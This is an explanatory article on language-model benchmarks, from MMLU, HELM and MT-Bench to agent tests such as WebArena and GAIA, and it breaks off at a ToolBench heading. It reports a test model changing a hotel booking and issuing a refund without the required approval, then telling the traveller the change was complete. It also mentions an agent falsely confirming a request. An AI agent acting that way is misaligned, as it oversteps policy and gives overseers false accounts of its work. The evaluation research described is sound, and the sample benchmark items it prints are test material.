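# Benchmarks for tool-using language-model agents: from MMLU and HELM to multi-step tool use

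## What a test of a tool-using model consists of

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring how well a system does them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress from year to year. The best-known early benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work like written exams. The model receives a question and is scored on the text it returns.

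Developers have since connected language models to other software, so that a model can look up an order, edit a file or pay out a refund. Each function that the model may use is a *tool*, and an *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Much of an agent's work consists of changes to bookings, files and databases that do not appear in its final answer. A test of an agent therefore needs parts that a written exam lacks, and a hotel booking can illustrate most of them.

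### One request, step by step

In one test task from ThinkingBox-Bench, Microsoft's benchmark of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, an employee on a business trip writes to a support agent and asks it to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval before the change. The hotel and the traveller are fictional, but the booking software works, and any change the agent makes is saved. In November, *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reported how one model handled the task.

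In the hotel tasks described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the model receives general instructions, a company policy of 3,684 words and descriptions of 38 tools before it receives the traveller's message. Of these tools, 28 only read records and 10 can change them.

A language model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, which software then executes. A sensible first step here is to look up the booking, as in the illustrative call below. The function and argument names come from another hotel task that Li and colleagues printed in full, and the booking reference is fictitious.

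```
{"name": "booking_api_get_booking",
 "arguments": {"booking_reference": "BKG-20260001", "customer_id": null}}
```

The booking software runs the function and sends back the record, also as text. In shortened form, the result might look like this:

```
{"booking_reference": "BKG-20260001", "room_type": "suite",
 "booking_value": "1450.00", "booking_status": "confirmed"}
```

The model can now call another function, `booking_api_modify_booking`, which accepts a new room type and makes the change whether or not a manager has approved it. Li and colleagues point out that an operation can be technically available and still be wrong under the policy. To act correctly, the model must apply a rule from the policy to the record it has just retrieved and leave the booking alone until a manager approves the change.

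Microsoft gave this task 20 times to Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose parameters anyone can download. In 15 of the 20 attempts the model changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller that the change was complete. In the other five it left the booking and the payments as they were, and all the records matched what the test required, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's results. (After further training, the same model left the booking alone in all 20.)

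After a failed attempt, the database shows a deluxe room, a refund and a closed ticket, none of them approved. If the attempt succeeds, the database still shows a suite and no money has moved, though the traveller may well see this as worse service.

Small as it is, this is a *composed task*, meaning a task that needs several tool calls, at least one of which depends on the result of an earlier one. The agent cannot apply the approval rule to a booking it has not looked up, and it cannot work out a refund before it knows the price of both rooms. The hotel tasks in Microsoft's benchmark take 8.8 actions on average, and the longest takes 19. Research on tool use began with something simpler, namely whether a model could pick the right function and write one valid call. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, trace the shift from that question to whether a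 whole chain of calls works. They write the execution of one call as

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s*′)

Here *d* is the tool, *u* the arguments and *s* the state of the software before the call. The call produces feedback *f*, which the model can read, and a new state *s*′, in which the next call runs. For example, if the agent issues a refund by mistake, every later lookup of the booking shows the refund, and the model plans its remaining steps based on that record.

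### Three things a test could score

A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with its messages, tool calls and tool results in order. Each of the 15 failed trajectories contains a final reply and a list of calls, and each attempt also altered records in the database. A test could score the reply, the calls or the altered records, and the verdicts would differ.

A chatbot-style check on whether the reply reports a completed request would pass all 15 violations and might well fail the five correct attempts. Requiring truthful replies would not help, because in the suite case the room did change, so the reply is true, but the attempt still fails. Comparing the reply with the booking does catch a different kind of failure. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that falsely confirms a traveller's request for a quiet room while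 the matching field in the booking stays empty.

Software can easily check whether each call names an existing function, has arguments in the right form and runs without an error. A call that changes the suite to a deluxe room can pass all these checks when its only fault is that it came before the approval. A stricter test could compare the agent's whole sequence of calls with a reference solution, but it would reject good work. Microsoft notes that an agent might open the support ticket first, skip an unnecessary lookup or retry after a temporary error, and still finish the task properly. Calls remain useful evidence when a task requires or forbids a particular action.

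The remaining thing to check is the final state of the database. A program can compare it with the state that a correct attempt would produce. In the suite task, this comparison reveals a wrong room type and a refund that should not exist. The refund is a *side effect*, a change beyond what the task required. The order of the calls does not affect the result, so an unusual but valid route passes. However, the check misses anything that is not recorded in a database. An agent that left every record correct but told the traveller something false about them would still pass. Li and colleagues accept that risk for 477 of their 507 tasks, and for the other 30 they also check a property of the final reply.

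Li and colleagues checked 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models for outward signs of success. About 85% of the failures ended with a proper closing message and no open question. In 81%, the agent had also made at least one call of the kind that changes records, and in 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. A grader that relied on all of these signs together would have passed two thirds of the failures. Li and colleagues deliberately chose weak signs. A patient reader with the policy and the whole trajectory would catch many of these failures, including the suite case, but each model made 10,140 attempts, so reading them all would take a lot of work.

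### The parts of the test

The hotel example already contains every part that such a test needs. A *task* is one problem as the test's author sets it up: the starting records, what the user wants, the rules that apply and the outcome that counts as correct. Li and colleagues write it as

*x* = (*b*₀, *g*, *T*, *U*, *C*)

where *b*₀ stands for the initial records, *g* for the user's goal, *T* for the available tools, *U* for the behaviour of the user and *C* for the checks. In the suite task, *b*₀ includes the $1,450 booking, and *C* includes the condition that the booking and its payments stay as they were. The agent never sees *C*. If it did, it could work backwards from the expected records without consulting the policy at all.

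The *environment* is the software and data that the tools act on, including its *state*, which is everything stored there at a given moment. For the hotel tasks, it is a miniature company with 17 database tables and only 98 rows, but the rows connect a booking to a customer and to earlier support tickets. Every attempt has to start from a fresh copy. Otherwise the second attempt at the suite task could start with a booking that the first had already moved to a deluxe room, and nobody could tell which attempt had made which change.

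People who write to customer support tend to leave out details, and a good agent asks for them. To test whether an agent does this, many benchmarks include a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer or colleague the agent talks to. Microsoft's version sends a fixed opening message, then gives further facts, such as a booking reference, only when asked. It has no tools and cannot see the database or the checks.

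The *harness* is the program around the model that supplies the instructions and tools, runs the loop and sets the limits. It passes the conversation so far to the model and examines the output. If the output contains a tool call, the harness has the call executed and adds the result to the conversation; if it contains a question for the traveller, the harness gets an answer from the simulated user. Then it passes everything to the model again. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a limit, for instance ten follow-up messages from the simulated user. Different instructions or a tighter limit can change how often the same model succeeds, so a result always describes a model together with its harness. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation uses the word for the entire apparatus, including the checks. The narrower meaning is more useful because it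 separates the parts that help the model act from the parts that judge it.

The *grader* is whatever determines whether an attempt passed, and it may apply one check or several. In the suite task, the grader is an ordinary program that compares the final database with the expected one and fails the attempt if any field is wrong. When a requirement concerns the wording of a reply, the grader can be a second language model, called a *model judge*. Microsoft uses one for narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent made clear that a quiet room depends on availability.

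A *score* combines many verdicts into one number. The simplest is the share of attempts that passed, which for Qwen3.8-27B is 25% on the suite task and 51.7% over all 507 tasks. Such an average doesn't measure consistency. A model that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest scores 50%, as does a model that passes each task on half of its attempts.

The agent and the environment need an agreed way to describe tools and send calls. Many recent tests use the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server provides a list of tools, with a description and an argument format for each. The harness shows the list to the model, forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results. Any harness that follows the standard can work with any server that does, so nobody has to write a new connection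 for each pair. In Microsoft's hotel tasks, one server provides the tools for bookings, support tickets, customer records and payments. MCP standardises only the calls, so Microsoft had to write a separate program that starts a new server for every attempt, loads the initial records and collects the changes at the end, using functions hidden from the agent.

A multiple-choice test needs almost none of this. Each question contains everything the model is supposed to work with, so the test needs no tools and no one to answer follow-up questions. The model's answer changes nothing outside the conversation, so there are no records to restore between attempts, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. The reply was a poor guide in the hotel case, but here it is what the test measures, and it can be graded by comparing its letter with the answer key. The harness is only a short script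 that sends each question to the model and extracts the chosen letter from the response.

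## What MMLU, BIG-bench, HELM and MT-Bench measure

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is one of the most widely used multiple-choice tests for language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it after models had reached human level on two older language tests, each within about a year of its release. BIG-bench and HELM followed in 2022 and MT-Bench in 2023. In all four, a model receives and returns text, but the kind of text and the scoring method differ.

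### MMLU: a four-option exam in 57 subjects

MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Every question has four options. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-form writing is hard to grade and has no standard measure of quality.

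Here is one of their school-mathematics items, slightly reworded, in the form in which it reaches the model:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school mathematics.

[up to five solved questions from the same subject]

Four daps are worth 7 yaps, and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps.
How many daps are worth 42 baps?
(A) 28  (B) 21  (C) 40  (D) 30
Answer:
```

Since 42 baps are worth 70 yaps, and 70 yaps are worth 40 daps, the right answer is C. The model doesn't have to write out any of this. A language model works by giving every possible next piece of text a probability, so the test program looks at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D after "Answer:" and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice *ŷ*:

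*ŷ* = the letter *o* in {A, B, C, D} with the highest *P*(*o* | prompt)

If C has a probability of 0.4, A has 0.3, and B and D have 0.1 each, the model's answer is C. If C is correct, the model earns a full mark, as it would with a probability of 0.99. It cannot decline to answer. The overall score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so subjects with more questions count for more.

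Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. In 2020, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions did no better than chance. A much smaller model trained specifically for question answering scored 48.9%. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the scores of high-scoring test-takers where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

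GPT-3's scores on individual subjects were more informative than its average. It scored 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. In one small demonstration, it correctly listed the order of arithmetic operations but failed to apply it, completing "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

MMLU is now *saturated*, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish the best models. Hendrycks and colleagues expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", but GPT-4 scored 86.4% less than three years later. By 2026 the leading models matched or exceeded the human baseline, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field.

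Errors in the test account for part of the gap between top MMLU scores and 100%. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of these questions contained an error. Because larger subjects make up more of the full test than of this sample, they adjusted for subject size and estimated an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole.

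Some of the errors are simple copying mistakes. In college chemistry, when a question ran over several lines in the original, part of it sometimes became option A, and the real option D disappeared. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In formal logic, the answer key lists one formula as correct and another as wrong, though they differ only in a pair of unnecessary brackets. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. In 33% of them, the answer key was wrong.

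Gema and colleagues argue that such errors change the ranking of models. When they removed the faulty virology questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place among dozens of models to first among only ten. Among those same ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and the ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly (86% to 93%). A gap of three questions is weak evidence for any ranking. The rise in Llama's own score, from 57% to 93%, is a firmer result, and it shows that the original score badly understated the model's knowledge of viruses.

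The main successor to MMLU is MMLU-Pro. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) removed trivial and faulty questions, added harder ones that need more reasoning, and raised the number of options from four to ten, which lowers the score for guessing from 25% to 10%. The new test has over 12,000 questions in 14 fields, according to *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026). *MMLU-Pro* also tried 24 prompt styles and found the new test less sensitive to wording, with scores varying by about 2 percentage points, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. Models also did better on MMLU-Pro when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, which had not been the case on MMLU.

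Models soon scored well on the harder test, MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1%, and Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, has since replaced MMLU-Pro in its index.

### BIG-bench: tasks from many contributors

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark of 2022, invited researchers everywhere to contribute tasks, so its contents were not limited by a single exam format. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) counts 204 tasks, in fields including linguistics, chemistry, biology and social behaviour. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the project as a community effort that included teams from OpenAI and Google. Human experts also worked through the tasks to check them and to provide scores for comparison with the models.

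Contributors could write a task as a JSON file or a Python program, according to Starlog's article on the benchmark's software. A JSON task is a fixed list of questions with accepted answers, much like a subject in MMLU, except that some tasks require a short written answer instead of a letter. A programmatic task can query the model repeatedly and base each new prompt on the last reply. In a number-guessing game, for example, the program could keep a secret number, tell the model whether each guess was too high or too low, and count the guesses. The model then has to read each result and use it, as an agent does. The game also has a small state, though it contains nothing like a customer's booking.

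The best model scores on BIG-bench were soon above the average human rater's on 65% of the tasks. Researchers responded with BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the tasks that were still difficult. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the selection left out tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline, or scoring other than multiple choice or exact match. It also left out tasks on which a model had already beaten the average human. The 23 remaining tasks include working out dates and keeping track of objects that people swap.

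These filters made the test easy to run but less useful for studying agents. They exclude a guessing game that a program scores by the number of turns, so the best-known benchmark derived from BIG-bench lacks the part of the original that came closest to interaction.

Average scores on BIG-Bench Hard also need careful interpretation, because random guessing earns much more on some tasks than on others. It earns 50% on the Boolean-expressions task, which has two possible answers, but about 5% on the object-counting task, which has 19.

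By 2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks. BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced each task with a much harder one that requires similar reasoning. At its release, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best model specially trained for reasoning scored 44.8%. Both figures are harmonic means, which drop sharply if a model does very badly on any task. For example, a model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

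In 2026, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 31B led LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard with 74.4%. That score is directly comparable with 44.8% only if both use the harmonic mean, and the leaderboard covers just nine models. Even so, within about a year, a fairly small model had overcome much of the difficulty of a test designed to outlast its predecessor.

### HELM: the same conditions for every model

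MMLU and BIG-bench score models mainly by the share of correct answers. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) objected in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that users also care about other qualities, and that results from different laboratories often could not be compared. Their benchmark, HELM, addresses both problems.

HELM is a grid. Each row is a *scenario*, which combines a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about books in English. Each column is a metric, and there are seven:

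| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How good or correct the model's outputs are |
| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy in the worst case when the wording changes, for example through typing errors |
| Fairness | Accuracy in the worst case when, for example, the dialect changes |
| Bias | Whether generated text treats social groups unevenly |
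| Toxicity | How often generated text is offensive |
| Efficiency | The resources that the model needs |

Liang and colleagues tested HELM's 16 core scenarios on seven metrics, covering 98 of the 112 possible combinations. They also ran 26 narrower scenarios on topics such as reasoning, disinformation and copied text.

HELM's other metrics reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone does not. On NarrativeQA, a scenario with questions about stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-best accuracy, 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the wording of the input changed slightly. The metrics can also conflict. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, changes that improved accuracy made calibration worse.

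HELM's rule that every model should work under the same conditions may have mattered more than its seven metrics. Before HELM, models had results on an average of 17.9% of its core scenarios, or about three out of 16. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. Even a shared dataset did not guarantee a fair comparison. On HellaSwag, some developers reported results for models trained specially for the test, and others for models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. Liang and colleagues found that changing only the details of the prompt could move a model's score on the same scenario from 30% to 80%, a change that can easily exceed the difference between two models.

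HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same scenarios, using the same metrics and prompts, with five solved examples in each prompt. This raised the average share of HELM's core scenarios on which each model had been tested from 17.9% to 96.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first in accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was among the top three in all three measures, although it was only a tenth of the size of the Microsoft and NVIDIA model. Both OpenAI's model and Anthropic's had received extra training in following instructions, which suggested that performance did not depend on size alone.

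Even when models are tested under identical conditions, one prompt may suit some models better than others. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does poorly in HELM may do well elsewhere.

This problem grew in later editions of HELM. HELM Lite cut the benchmark to ten scenarios, including MMLU, to reduce computing costs, according to *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025). In December 2025 Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind HELM, published HELM Arabic, with seven tests in Arabic. By then many models could write out long reasoning before answering. To keep conditions equal, the centre switched this reasoning off where possible and excluded all other reasoning models. The comparison was fair, but it left out some models and tested others in a mode their users might not choose.

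HELM has become a software framework with leaderboards for fields such as medicine and finance, and its newer datasets include MMLU-Pro. The software entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Maintenance mode usually means bug fixes but little new development.

### MT-Bench: conversations with a model as judge

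By 2023 people were using chatbots for letters, travel plans and computer code, which have no answer key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noticed that older benchmarks could hardly distinguish a raw language model from a chatbot that people clearly preferred. In their example, two models each get an MMLU question about the central bank and then a request for three examples of how its policy affects daily life. Both choose the right option and would get the same mark on MMLU, but the raw model then repeats itself, while the chatbot gives three usable examples.

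MT-Bench contains 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has two turns. In one writing question, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The model's first reply stays in the conversation, so the second can build on it.

A model judge, originally GPT-4, grades the replies. It can give each reply a mark out of ten, and the final score is then the average of 160 marks. It can also compare two models' replies and pick the better one or declare a tie. For questions with a correct answer, as in mathematics, the judge can receive a reference solution.

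Early scores show that MT-Bench and MMLU measure different things. Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 35.2% on MMLU and 2.74 out of ten on MT-Bench. After further training on about 3,000 good conversations, it scored 37.3% and 5.95. The training added almost no new knowledge, but GPT-4, which grades MT-Bench, rated the model's answers much higher. Zheng and colleagues concede that such training may mainly teach a model the style that GPT-4 rates highly, so it is important to know how closely GPT-4's ratings match people's.

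The MT-Bench study compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes on answers from six models, cast by 58 people with expert-level knowledge, mostly graduate students. *Agreement* is the chance that two randomly chosen judges, for example GPT-4 and a person, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of cases, and people agreed with one another in 81%.

Those two figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With all votes included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of first-turn comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 63%. Random verdicts would have agreed in 50% of cases without ties and 33% with them. The well-known figure of 85% thus rests on 859 of 1,343 comparisons. Both versions support the claim that GPT-4 could stand in for a person about as well as another person could, but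 not the stronger claim that its verdicts were 85% correct.

Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two models, from about 70% for similarly good models to nearly 100% when one was much better. Comparisons near the top of a leaderboard are mostly between similarly good models.

Zheng and colleagues tested the judges for several biases:

- *Position.* They generated two similar answers to each question and showed them to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and in 30% it preferred whichever answer came first. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in 23.8%. The test is severe, because even a person might struggle to choose between such similar answers. The remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times.
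- *Length.* They took 23 answers that contained a list and made each longer by adding a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time. GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time, or in two of the 23 cases.
- *Self-preference.* GPT-4's own answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and for Claude-v1 the difference was 25 points. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. The data were too few to settle whether this bias exists.

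Reasoning errors may be more serious than any of these biases. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 comparisons of answers to math questions. In at least one case, the wrong answer misled it on a problem it could solve on its own. When GPT-4 was given its own separately produced solution as a reference, it failed in three of the 20.

This remedy has limits on harder material. *JudgeBench* (2024) contains pairs of answers, only one of which is objectively correct. GPT-4o, a later model, was instructed to write its own reference answer first, and it picked the correct answer from each pair 56.57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model that matches people's taste in travel writing can therefore still be poor at judging whether a difficult answer is right. Newer models are better at mathematics, so the exact figures are out of date, but anyone who uses a model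 as a judge still has to check its verdicts on the kind of material it will grade.

GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of ten on MT-Bench in 2023, which left later models very little room to score higher. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one successor, Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts from real users and uses a GPT-4 judge to compare each reply with one from a fixed reference model.

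These prompts come from Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues launched alongside MT-Bench. Visitors to the site put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Now called Arena, it remained a prominent leaderboard in 2026. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored between 1,481 and 1,503 on a scale similar to chess ratings. Under the usual rating formula, a model that leads by 22 points should win about 53% of its contests. Arena ratings have not saturated as MT-Bench scores did, but they too now differ only slightly among the leading models.

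### What "static" means

People who build tests for agents often call the older benchmarks static. This can mean that the questions never change, so models eventually master them or are trained on them. Most agent benchmarks have the same problem, including Microsoft's fixed list of 507 tasks.

For agents, the complaint concerns whether a model's actions affect what happens later in a task. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so nothing the model does affects what comes next, and the same is true of most of BIG-bench and HELM. In MT-Bench, the model's first answer can affect its second, as one of the mathematics questions shows. The user first asks for the value of *f*(2), given *f*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14, and then asks for a value of *x* for which *f*(*x*) = 0. Since *f*(2) = 0, a model that answers the first question correctly already has an answer to the second, while a model that gets the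 first wrong may get the second wrong too. But the user's second message is the same whatever the model replied to the first. In BIG-bench's programmatic tasks, even the next message can depend on the model's reply.

"Static" is therefore too sweeping a description of all four. They all lack any state beyond the text of a conversation, so no action changes anything. A multiple-choice question could test whether a model knows the approval rule from the hotel example, but not whether it follows the rule when it has a working booking tool. GPT-3's trouble with the order of operations was an early sign that models can state a rule without following it.

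The model also rarely has to obtain a result and then use it. The question about daps and baps has two dependent steps, since the model needs the number of yaps to work out the number of daps, but the question contains everything required for the first step. An agent that needs a room price has to look it up, notice if the lookup failed or returned the wrong booking, and use the right price in the next call.

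Researchers can add tool use to an old benchmark. *ART* (2023) describes a system that breaks BIG-bench tasks into steps, calls external tools for some of them, for example to run Python code, and continues with the results. This tests more than the original questions did, but a grader that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a model that used its tools well from one that already knew the answer. Calculations also have no lasting effects, unlike a mistaken booking or payment, which someone would have to correct.

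Finally, errors do not carry forward. A model that answers 90% of MMLU's questions correctly scores 90%, regardless of which ones it misses. But if a task has nine dependent steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can never repair a mistake, it would complete the task 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the time. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct an error, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a model can score high on an exam and still complete a low share of tasks.

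The older tests' simplicity also makes them cheap to run. MMLU's main test set needs 14,079 short queries and no written answers, and MT-Bench needs 160 replies. HELM was very large for its time, with 17.4 million queries to 30 models, yet the commercial models cost only $38,001 to query and the others took about 19,500 GPU hours. An agent test, by contrast, requires a new model query after almost every tool call, and often a second model to play the user.

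These benchmarks are also easy to repeat. Two laboratories that test the same model on MMLU with the same prompt and answer key should get nearly the same score. Liang and colleagues published every HELM prompt and reply so that others could check their work. MT-Bench is harder to repeat because its scores depend on a judge model that a company may change or withdraw.

The breadth of these benchmarks is hard to match with tests that run in working software. Somebody has to build a booking system before an agent can change a booking, whereas a new MMLU subject needs only a hundred or so questions with reliable answers. A broad exam can also help explain why an agent fails. If an agent makes mistakes in tax returns, a separate set of tax questions can help show whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to apply it.

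Models are also easier to compare on these benchmarks than on agent benchmarks. Liang and colleagues had to hold the scenarios, metrics and prompts constant, and changing the prompt alone could shift scores by 50 percentage points. For an agent, testers also have to hold constant the tools, the starting records, the simulated user's behaviour and the limit on the number of turns. In 2026, Stanford HAI still described benchmarks for tool-using agents as underdeveloped and harder to standardise than ordinary tests.

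## The first benchmarks in which models could act

In the second half of 2023, four research teams published AgentBench, WebArena, GAIA and ToolBench, benchmarks in which a model could run a command, open a web page or call an online service, read the result and then decide what to do next. Of the models tested, GPT-4, released that March, did best on all four. Two of the teams also tested people, who did far better than GPT-4.

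### AgentBench: eight environments

Most earlier tests of this kind, many of them text-based games, covered a single setting. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models in eight settings. Three involve code: a Linux command line, a set of databases and a large store of linked facts. Three are games: a card battle, riddles that the model solves by asking yes-or-no questions, and a simulated household described in text. The last two are online shopping and web browsing. The test set has 1,091 problems, which take an estimated 5 to 35 turns each, depending on the setting.

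On every turn, the model receives the instruction and the conversation so far, then writes a short thought and one action, such as a shell command. One command-line task is to make all files in a directory read-only except the user's own. This is a composed task because the agent has to find out who owns each file before changing the right ones. It also changes the environment. If the conversation grows beyond 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the harness drops the oldest messages and reports to the model how many are missing.

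Each environment has its own measure of success. For the command line, the databases and the household, it is the share of tasks completed, and for the riddles, it is the share of the hidden story that the model works out. Liu and colleagues divide a model's score in each environment by the average score of all 27 models, then average the eight results, so a typical model gets about 1. GPT-4 got 4.01, Anthropic's Claude 2 got 2.49, and the best model with downloadable parameters, Meta's CodeLlama-34B, got 0.96. Commercial models averaged 2.15, and downloadable ones averaged 0.51. The main results include no human score.

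GPT-4's results varied widely between environments. It completed 78% of the 50 household tasks but only 32% of the database tasks, fewer than the generally weaker GPT-3.5, which completed 36.7%. Across all models, 53% of database attempts ended because the output was in the wrong format, and 64% of household attempts ended with an action that the environment doesn't allow. Liu and colleagues mostly blame poor instruction-following. But the database harness didn't let models retry after a format error, so the scores also reflect how strict the harness was.

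### WebArena: working copies of websites

AgentBench took its browsing tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of saved web pages, so an agent can reach only pages that were saved in advance. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead provides working websites, built with open-source software and filled with data from real sites. They are an online shop, a forum like Reddit, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and an administration site for shop owners. Agents can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Everything runs on the tester's own machines, so an agent can buy, post and delete without affecting anyone, and a script can then restore the same starting state.

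The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. One task is to plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums. The agent finds the museums on Wikipedia, locates them on the map to work out a short route, and writes the result into a file on the programmers' site.

At each step, the agent receives the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current page. In the main experiments, the content is a compact text list of numbered links, buttons and fields. If the list contains `[1582] Add to Cart`, the agent can write `click [1582]`. It can also type, scroll, switch tabs or go to an address.

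The grading method depends on the task. When the user wants information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference, either by exact match, by looking for required words, or by using GPT-4 as a judge where the wording can vary. When the user wants something done, a program inspects the website. One task is to ask on the forum whether you need a car in New York. The program finds the agent's latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". This check is crude, since a post announcing that someone has just bought a car in NYC would also pass. Later audits found errors in WebArena's grading.

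The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students tried one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24% of these tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or doing only part of it.

GPT-4 reached 14.41% on WebArena only after Zhou and colleagues removed an instruction to stop if it believed a task could not be done. Some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list. With the instruction, GPT-4 recognised 78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 55% of the possible ones, and its overall score was 11.70%. Without it, GPT-4 scored higher overall but recognised only 44% of the impossible tasks.

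### GAIA: short answers that take many steps

WebArena covers a few sites in depth, while *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) lets agents use the open web. Its 466 questions are easy to understand but tedious to answer, and some come with a file, such as a spreadsheet, a picture or a recording. Each question has one short correct answer: a number, a few words or a list.

GAIA doesn't prescribe any tools. The model receives the question, any attached file and instructions for formatting the answer. What it sees and does after that depends on its harness, which might offer a search engine, a browser, a file reader and a way to run Python code.

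One question concerns a clinical trial of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in acne patients from January to May 2018. The user wants the actual enrolment listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The person who wrote the question recorded eight steps, which come down to these:

1. Search for "nih" and open the NIH website.
2. Search the site for "h pylori acne" and select clinical trials.
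3. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
4. Check that its dates are January to May 2018.
5. Open the table view, find "Actual Enrollment" and read off the number, 90.

An agent could do this with a few tool calls, but it would have to make them in order. It can't open the trial's record until a search returns the address, and it can't check the dates until it opens the record. The date check is easy to skip because the same field in a different trial's record could contain an equally plausible number. The grader would compare that number with 90 and fail the attempt.

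This is a Level 1 question, although Level 1 questions normally take no more than five steps. Level 2 questions usually take five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 has no limit. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find that person's astronaut group, compare its members' time in space, leave out anyone who never flew, and give the shortest time in minutes. If it picks the wrong astronaut, it may search the wrong group and give a wrong answer even if it does every later step correctly.

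GAIA's grader ignores small differences in format but otherwise requires an exact match. It doesn't consider how the agent found the answer. GPT-4 without any tools got some of the browsing questions right, mostly because the facts were in its training data. GAIA's agents only need to click and read. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, because agents on live sites could spam the owners. GAIA's composed tasks therefore leave no lasting changes for a grader to inspect, unlike WebArena's.

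People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins (ChatGPT's add-on tools at the time) answered 15%. It scored 30.3% on Level 1, 9.7% on Level 2 and 0% on Level 3, even though a person chose the plugins for each question. AutoGPT, an early harness that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, scored 0.4% on Level 2, below the 2.6% that GPT-4 scored without tools.

### ToolBench: a catalogue of 16,464 web functions

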